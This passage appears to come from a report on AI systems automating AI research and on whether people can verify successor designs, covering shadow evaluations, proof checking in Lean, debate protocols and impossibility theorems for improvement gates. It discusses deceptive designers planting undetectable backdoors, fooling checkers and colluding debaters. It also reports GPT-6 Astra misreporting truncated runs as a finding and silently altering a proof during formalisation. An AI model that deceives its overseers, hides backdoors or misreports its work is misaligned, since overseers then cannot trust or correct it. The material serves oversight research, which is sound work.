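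TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Its experiments also run one at a time on a single GPU, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. A leading laboratory has to decide which experiments to run in parallel on thousands of chips, and it sometimes does not learn for weeks whether it chose well.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could produce a whole piece of research. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

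They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first paper's research question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second paper's was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model for tables was given. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional credit for GPUs.

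The agent's paper on personas got a 2 and its paper on tables got a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one fault in their scaffold that the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

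The agents' first hypotheses were good and resembled the original authors' early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

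AI reviewers told the two agents about many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They did not invent results to make their papers look better, and they dropped claims that their experiments did not support.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold for coding agents. This agent used real data and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly, and this agent also ended with a negative result. The original scaffold therefore can't explain all of the failures.

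The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. More seriously, no person attempted the questions with the same six days and budget, so although the agents fell short of a good conference paper, the study doesn't show that a skilled researcher would have produced one in that time. The agents also had to hand in a paper, even if it would have been better to report that they had no answer yet.

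### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a single attempt without help, and about as much background information as a new employee.

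In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders assessed the models' work against requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. This does not mean that they could do 65% of the job. The paper explains that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

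An AI model can run an experiment successfully and still misinterpret the results. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, and an automatic test would have caught the error only if someone had thought to check for it.

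Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

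Epoch studies AI but does not build frontier models, so its tasks provide little evidence about skills such as planning a large training run. Some, such as designing a chart in Epoch's style, have nothing to do with building AI. Outputs are also held to the standard for finished work, although employees can usually revise a first draft after a colleague comments on it.

### Why the results differ

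The shadow evaluations used older models than the best ones in TasteVal, but this explains only part of the difference in results. Opus 4.8 wrote the two rejected papers, which fell far short of the standard, even though it nearly matched the best expert on TasteVal. Its multiplier was 0.84, compared with the expert's 1, and 0.80 when it also wrote its own code, as it did in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier almost three times as high and might write a better paper. But Epoch's November test used some of the newest models available, and they still fell short on work that required judgement.

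A larger difference is that TasteVal gives the model a score to aim for, so a model that tries a bad idea soon gets feedback that its score has not improved. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, which data would be convincing and when a failed experiment justified giving up.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score by hiding it on four of their tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, and they had to make their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks, but both were in the direction that the shadow evaluations would suggest. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who also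 lacked it.

The tests also define success differently. A multiplier of 2.3 means that a model reached a certain score with less computation than the best expert, whether or not that score was good. A conference reviewer or an employer judges whether the result is good enough, so work with a high multiplier can still be rejected. People often fail to meet the conference standard too, since the leading AI conferences reject most submissions.

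The shadow evaluations also covered only two questions, so the two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Before the evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely an agent was to get at least a weak accept, and the median answer was 30%. An agent with that chance on each question would still fail on both 49% of the time. The record of how the agents worked is stronger evidence, because the same mistakes appeared with different questions, models and scaffolds.

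### Choosing the question

RE-Bench, TasteVal and the shadow evaluations gave the agents a question to work on, but a system that directs its own research would also have to choose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing. With less reasoning, it agreed on only 48%. The standard error for 92 pairs is about five percentage points, so even the 60% result is only about two standard errors above chance.

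Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, because the experts may be wrong about which project would succeed. Carrying out the research avoids this problem. In each of five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a system chose its own question and wrote a paper about it. Two AI models then reviewed the papers. They could search the web but did not see the code or data, so they could easily have missed an experiment that did not do what the paper described.

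*rTaste* (2026) adds a check of the experiment. A research agent proposes a follow-up to a published paper, a second model carries it out, and an auditor compares the experiment with the proposal. A well-supported negative result can earn full marks for research value, so the agent does not have to choose experiments that are likely to succeed. But it must start from an existing paper, which leaves it much less to choose than a researcher deciding what to work on next.

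## When checking a design is easier than finding it

The researchers who graded the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations did not have to redo the research. Checking work often takes less effort than producing it, which is the main reason to hope that people, or a weaker AI system, could oversee a stronger AI system that designs successors. Complexity theory has an exact version of this idea, but it covers only some kinds of claim.

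### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that whenever an algorithm can check proofs of "yes" answers quickly, some algorithm can also find the answer quickly.

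The standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula made of variables that can be true or false, the problem is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. One such formula is

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Setting a and c to true and b to false makes the formula true, and anyone can confirm this by checking its three parts. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, but checking any one of them takes only one pass through the formula.

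An algorithm that only answered "yes" or "no" to whether a formula can be made true would be enough to find a setting of the variables that makes it true. We could set the first variable to true and ask whether the formula can still be made true. If the answer is "no", we change the variable to false. Repeating this for each variable takes about 300 questions for 300 variables. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a 1,000-character program that passes a given list of tests, or weights that make a small network fit its examples, whenever they exist.

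P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists also think P ≠ NP, but they quote another theorist, Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof is not far off. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long seen as a warm-up for it. Aaronson responded in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) by raising his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

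A proof either way might change little in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that if P ≠ NP, existing programs may still solve most of the cases people care about. A result from October 2026 illustrates the first possibility. Under the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per clause needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis, as did Anthropic (2026) in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent in OpenAI's time bound grows like n log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That is less than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough, though the time bound still grows faster than any polynomial. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation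 of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects to using P ≠ NP as evidence that checking is generally easier than finding. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP implies only that some of those problems are hard to solve. For other problems, checking can be harder than finding. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

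Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that a checker does not have to judge every program. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The checker can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts.

Similarly, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a moment, but nobody has published a fast way to tell whether an arbitrary 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. If the checker also requires the two primes, the check is easy, because fast primality tests exist. On Christiano's view, verification therefore depends on whether the designer can supply a design together with an argument that the checker can follow.

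Wentworth worries about a designer who wants to deceive and so looks for designs that seem fine to the checker but are not. He points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he says, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that hardly anyone would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a cheat is often enough to make delegation work.

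Christiano adds that a second AI system can help the checker. It is hard to show that software has no security flaws, but if the second system points out a flaw, people can usually confirm it. He looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, because people would tend not to notice when they had failed to recognise a trick. In software, at least, someone who has found a real flaw can prove it by exploiting it.

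Suppose an untrusted AI system designs a successor, and a team of engineers rejects anything they don't understand. This works reasonably well for changes to the scaffold or the training code, because the designer can explain each line and the engineers can ask for simpler code, but it works badly for the weights of a finished network. A list of 100 billion numbers comes with no explanation of how the network works, so the engineers must either reject every network or accept weaker evidence, such as test scores. For weights, Wentworth's objection is the stronger one, and the designer's willingness to try again does not help.

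Asking for another design also carries a risk. If one bad design in a thousand fools the engineers, the chance that they accept at least one reaches 63% after a thousand bad submissions.

### Claims about every input

A checker can confirm that a program passes 500 tests by running them, but "this program never fails" is a claim about every possible input. One failing input refutes it, but passing on one input does almost nothing to establish it. Problems like this, whose "no" answers have short proofs, form a class called co-NP. If every true claim in co-NP also had a short proof, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. But if P = NP, both classes would equal P, and such claims would be easy to check.

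Testing cannot rule out rare failures. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token prompts, too many to test them all. If it passes three million tests on randomly chosen prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in a million prompts chosen the same way. At a billion such prompts a day, that still allows up to about a thousand failures a day. Testing also does not protect against an untrusted designer, who can make the model fail on a prompt that would almost never come up in testing and then send it that prompt.

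*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that deciding whether any input in a given range leads a neural network to an output in a forbidden range is NP-complete. The result covers networks in which each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof translates satisfiability into this problem.

In the translation, each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The part of the formula "a or b or c" becomes

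1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the parts, and the forbidden output is a total equal to the number of parts. Extra nodes stop inputs between 0 and 1 from cheating. An input that produces the forbidden output is then a setting that satisfies the formula, so a fast method for verifying all networks would also solve satisfiability.

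Katz and colleagues also built a program that verifies such networks. They tried it on 45 small networks designed to tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 hidden nodes. Each node is either on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, but the program ruled out most of them without examining them individually. It proved some of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on the rest.

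As with training, the hardness result is about the worst case, and a cooperative designer could choose a network that is easy to verify. Language models are far from easy to verify, because they have billions of weights and nobody has defined "gives no dangerous advice" as a range of outputs.

### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

A designer who wants to hide something can deliberately create the worst case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly plants a backdoor. The company holds a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to get the answer it wants from the classifier. To anyone without the key, the classifier seems to behave like one trained honestly.

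"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if digital signatures are secure, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test that only feeds the classifier inputs and reads its outputs can find an input where it differs from the honest version. The paper also proves, under other cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple kinds of network even a client who has the weights and the training data can't tell the backdoored version from the honest one.

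The second result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to inspect a successor's weights, but it covers much simpler networks than language models. It also depends on the trainer secretly choosing the random numbers used in training. A client could avoid this attack by repeating the training with its own random numbers, but it would have to pay for the training again. The first result applies to every classifier, so no amount of outside testing can guarantee that an untrusted designer's system has no backdoor.

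A client may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for doing this. The basic idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear rule, meaning the answer for x + r is the answer for x plus the answer for r. To get the answer for x, the client picks a random r, asks the model for the answers for x + r and for r, and subtracts the second from the first. If addition wraps around, like hours on a clock, x + r is just as random as r, so neither query is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, this method gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time for any x. Repeating the process and taking the most common result reduces the error further.

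The method relies on the correct answers following a rule that the attacker can't change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that versions of it work for linear rules, polynomial rules and one other family. No comparable rule connects the right answers to different requests for advice.

### Questioning a stronger system

A checker that can ask questions can verify much more than one that only reads a finished argument. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power that may give false answers. The checker chooses some of the questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

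Suppose a prover claims that all four settings of a and b satisfy "a or b", when only three do. The checker first replaces the formula with a + b − ab, which gives 1 for true and 0 for false but can also be evaluated at other numbers. The checker then asks the prover for a formula in a that gives the sum of this expression over b = 0 and b = 1. The correct formula is a + 1. Its values at a = 0 and a = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so a prover who claims 4 has to send a different formula whose values add up to 4, such as 2a + 1.

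The checker now picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, so the prover has to defend the claim that 5 + b − 5b adds up to 11 over b = 0 and b = 1, when the real total is 6. With more variables, they repeat this step for each one until every variable has a number and the checker can evaluate the original expression. A lie in one round almost always forces another in the next, because the false formula and the true one are different straight lines, which meet at one point at most, and the checker is unlikely to pick that point. More complicated formulas can meet at more points, so the checker picks from a larger range of numbers.

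If the formula describes the inputs on which a system fails, a count of zero means that the system never fails. A checker can therefore confirm a claim about 2³⁰⁰ inputs in about 300 rounds. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, a result known as IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs). The method's practical weakness is that even an honest prover may have to add up all 2³⁰⁰ cases.

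In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges who won. If one system claims that a chess position is a win against any defence, the other picks a defence, the first picks a reply, and so on, so the judge sees a single game instead of every possible one. They showed that with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. A judge who hears only one system's argument can do so only for questions in NP. The guarantee assumes that the two systems do not collude and that the judge can assess the last step correctly, which has to be tested by experiment.

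Real debaters can't play perfectly, and a dishonest one can take advantage of this. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Suppose Alice claims that a 300-digit number has no factors except 1 and itself. She splits the possible factors into two halves and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows from a quick test that the number does have a factor, but he can't tell which half it is in without finding it. If the smaller factor has about 150 digits, he would have to choose the correct half about 500 times in a row. In this case the judge could run the quick test, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find an error, because some of them are correct.

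*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the work an honest debater has to do. It assumes that a long computation produces the right answer, that a person could judge each step, and that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation. If the debaters disagree about the result of a billion steps, they can compare their results at the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement. Repeating this about 30 times narrows the disagreement to a single step, which is the only one the judge checks. When the steps depend on uncertain human judgements, the method also assumes that small errors in those judgements have little effect on the final answer. The method does not help Bob, because he can't carry out the search for the factor.

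The same three researchers addressed Bob's problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and does not have to say which one is false. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability should be higher or lower. As the estimator, Bob could give each half an equal chance of containing the factor, and Alice could not show that his probabilities were too high or too low without knowing where the factor was.

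Under the protocol's assumptions, an honest debater needs only about as much computation as a dishonest one. The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that the final answer must not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A chain of 500 steps that must all be right fails this condition, because if each step independently has a 99.8% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. Ordinary mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal system.

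### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, mathematicians had to check a large amount of work by an AI system that could do mathematics they could not. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the conjectures and found its proof impossible to read without help from an AI model.

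Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. This is Christiano's arrangement in practice, in which the designer supplies an argument in a form that a much weaker checker can follow. Checking can still take a lot of computing power. The mathematician who tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not have enough memory until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

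OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error was in one of them and that the other two relied on its result. None of the three had Lean code, which fits the idea that Lean catches such errors. But this is weak evidence, because there was only one error and a manuscript chosen at random had a 55% chance of having no Lean code.

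Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would accept no proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong.

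Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, is more worried about mistakes in translating theorems into Lean than about faults in Lean itself, although Lean's developers had to fix a fault in its core in 2026.

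People can do this check when the statement is short enough. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement about the exponential time hypothesis with the result it was meant to express, and found it correct for a slightly weaker time bound. But a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. For the classification of finite simple groups, a check would have to cover about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

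A correct Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a proof that factorised it wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model corrected the factorisation without noting the change and returned a valid proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In one place, the manuscript bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. The Lean code still establishes the theorem, but the mismatch matters to people who read the manuscript to learn why the theorem is true, as engineers might read a designer's explanation of a successor.

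If approving a successor required a formal proof of its safety, someone would first have to define safety formally. Mathematicians agree on what the Hodge conjecture means, but stating it for a computer still took thousands of lines. There is no such agreement about what makes an AI system safe. If the untrusted designer also wrote the definition, the successor could be dangerous even with a flawless proof that it met that definition.

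## Why no automatic test accepts exactly the improvements

A developer might want an automatic gate that takes a parent system and a proposed successor and accepts the successor exactly when it is better. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no program that always gives an answer can have both properties for every possible parent and successor.

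### Two older theorems

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is about properties of what programs do, not how they are written. "Adds two numbers correctly" is such a property, because two programs that always give the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can tell for every program whether it has the property.

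The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* turns a checker for any such property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program adds correctly. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that first runs P and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly if P stops and never produces an answer if P runs forever. Running the checker on it would therefore show whether P stops, which no program can determine for every P.

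The theorem does not cover questions about a program's length or speed, because two programs with the same outputs can differ in both.

Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) explains that we can therefore write programs with an extra instruction, GetSelf, that returns the program's own text. An ordinary program can get the same effect with two parts, A and B. Part A contains the text of B and passes it to B. Part B uses that text to reconstruct the text of A, then puts it in front of the text it received, which gives the text of the whole program. As in von Neumann's constructor, the text of B is used both as instructions and as data to copy.

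### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

Moser and colleagues use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Take a parent that outputs 0, and any gate that always answers. The candidate, Q, does the following when given the input 0:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs the gate on the parent and this text.
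3. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and 1 if the gate rejects.

Q always stops, because the gate always returns a verdict. If the gate accepts Q, then Q outputs 0 and is no better than the parent, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects Q, then Q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The same trick works for almost any other score. If the score measures chess strength, Q could play like a beginner when the gate accepts it and like a grandmaster when the gate rejects it. The proof requires only that the score depend on what a program does and that one possible behaviour score higher than another.

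The argument depends on the gate always returning a verdict. A different gate might run each candidate for as long as it takes and accept it if it outputs 1. Given Q, this gate would run Q, which would run the gate, which would run Q again, and so on forever. Q would never output anything, so the gate would be correct never to accept it, but a developer waiting for a verdict could not tell whether one would ever come.

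For a fixed parent, "improves on the parent" is a property of what a program does, so Rice's theorem rules out an automatic test that accepts exactly the improvements. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their mathematical tools are all classical. They add a way to construct, for any given test, an explicit candidate that it misclassifies, along with Lean proofs of their main theorems and a version of the result for search.

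A developer may not need a verdict on every candidate, only a searcher that reads the code of a proposal generator and returns one improvement from its list, or reports that there are none. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always do this either. Their proof uses a generator that lists one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the parent. The special candidate runs the searcher on the generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher picks a copy of the parent, that is not an improvement either. If the searcher reports that there are no improvements, it is wrong, because the special candidate then outputs 1 and is an improvement.

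Letting the test make random choices does not help. Suppose a test flipped ten coins and judged every candidate correctly with a probability of at least two thirds. A program without coins could run this test on all 1,024 possible sequences of flips and take the majority verdict. That program would judge every candidate correctly, which no program can do.

Keeping the gate secret may stop a particular designer from writing the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and a designer who learns which proposals the gate accepted and rejected may become able to predict its decisions.

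### Testing within limits

In practice, developers put limits on their tests. Suppose the score counts only an output that arrives within a million steps, and the generator makes 1,000 proposals, taking at most a million steps for each. A gate can run the parent and every candidate up to the limit and compare the results. Generating and testing the candidates takes at most about two billion steps, or two seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Moser and colleagues prove that such exhaustive testing never accepts a candidate that fails to improve the time-limited score, and always finds an improvement if the list contains one.

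Q no longer makes the gate err. If Q finished within the time limit, its run would include the gate's run, which would include a simulation of Q's entire run. Q's run would then have to be longer than itself, which is impossible. Q therefore runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. A candidate that predicts the verdict without running the gate can't make the gate err either, because the gate bases its verdict on what the candidate outputs.

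If Q keeps running after the limit, it eventually gets the gate's result, a rejection, and outputs 1. Q is therefore an improvement by the original score, which has no time limit, but the gate rejected it. The limits make a perfect gate possible only by changing what counts as an improvement.

Even a test that is possible in principle can take too long. Moser and colleagues extend their result to programs that act in a simulated environment, provided the environment is finite and its probabilities are exactly computable. But if each step can lead to ten observations, a 20-step test has up to 10²⁰ possible histories to examine.

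### Scores that rise while performance falls

A time-limited score can be misleading even when no candidate refers to the gate. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one raises the time-limited score but lowers the true score, the number of tasks the system would eventually get right. With four tasks, the series has two updates. A correct answer is "fast" if it comes within the time limit and "slow" if it comes later.

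| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| After the first update | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After the second update | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each update in a series speeds up one task and breaks another that was already too slow to finish within the test's time limit. A gate that tests perfectly within that limit would accept every update. With 1,000 tasks, the series could continue for 500 updates, and the system would lose half of its correct answers.

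Whether this is a real loss depends on what the system is for. A collision warning that arrives too late is useless, so the time-limited score may be the right one for a warning system. A system that proves theorems can usually take longer.

A test with a time limit long enough for the slow answers would give the original and its two updates scores of 4, 3 and 2. Developers who ran this test after every update would reject the first update. If they ran it only after the second, they would find that half of the correct answers were lost, and could return to the original if they had kept it. Moser and colleagues recommend short tests for each update and a longer one from time to time. The search for the Lion optimizer used a similar remedy when its proxy score kept rising but performance on larger models fell.

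The longer test also has a limit, so the same construction with even slower answers would defeat it. It is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the designer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Gates that demand a proof

A gate could instead accept a candidate only if it comes with a proof that it improves on the parent, as in the Gödel machine. Such a gate is sound if its formal system proves only true statements about programs, and it always reaches a result because checking a proof always ends. But Moser and colleagues show that a sound gate of this kind must reject infinitely many real improvements.

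Suppose the candidate outputs 1 at once, and the parent will also output 1 if it ever stops. The candidate is then an improvement exactly when the parent runs forever. If every such improvement had a proof, we could solve the halting problem by running the parent while searching through all proofs. Either the parent would stop, or we would find a proof that it never does. Since no program can solve the halting problem, some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were only finitely many, we could include a list of them in the program and still solve the halting problem.

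In this example, the hard part is proving that the parent fails. If the parent is known to output 0, a record of the candidate's run is enough to prove that the candidate is better. But when the score requires correct answers on every input, the hard part can be proving that the candidate succeeds. For example, a candidate might, on input n, run some program P for n steps, then give a wrong answer if P has stopped and the right one otherwise. This candidate is correct on every input exactly when P never stops, and for infinitely many choices of P, P never stops but the system contains no proof of this. Adding axioms would make some of these cases provable, but infinitely many would remain unprovable.

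A developer could accept this limit if enough improvements have proofs. It would be strange to write a candidate whose correctness depends on whether P stops, and Christiano argued that the developer can ask for another design.

### Scrivens's bound for learned gates

Many gates are classifiers, which estimate from some features of a change whether it is acceptable, without running every case or requiring a proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies how such a gate performs over a long series of random changes to a system's weights. The gate in that paper tests whether each change is safe, not whether it is an improvement.

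Let δ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts, and t the share of safe changes that it accepts. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that

t ≤ C × δᵝ,

where C and β depend on how different safe and unsafe changes look to the gate, and β is between 0 and 1. If the gate becomes stricter in order to let through fewer unsafe changes, it also lets through fewer safe ones.

For example, suppose the gate gives each change a safety rating. The ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe changes and on 1 for safe ones. To accept only one in a million unsafe changes, the gate must require a rating of at least 4.75, which only about 87 in a million safe changes reach. (The inequality alone would give a limit of 272.) Scrivens therefore concludes that a classifier can accept at most about 87 changes in a million steps if the false acceptance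 rates over all the steps add up to 1. A gate that relies on proof could accept about 500,000.

Scrivens also considers an endless series of changes. The false acceptance rates must then have a finite sum, or the system will almost certainly accept an unsafe change. If they shrink like 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, the acceptance rates for safe changes also have a finite sum, and the system eventually stops changing. This conclusion can fail if the false acceptance rates shrink only just fast enough to have a finite sum, but the ceiling for a million steps still applies.

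The proof-based gate starts from a system already known to be safe by some margin. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried it on a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. The robot cleared every obstacle by at least 0.326 units. Suppose the robot's path shifts by at most 44.6 units for each unit the weights move. Then moving the weights by less than 0.326/44.6, or about 0.0073, can't cause a collision in the tested scenarios. The gate accepts any change smaller than this without running the robot.

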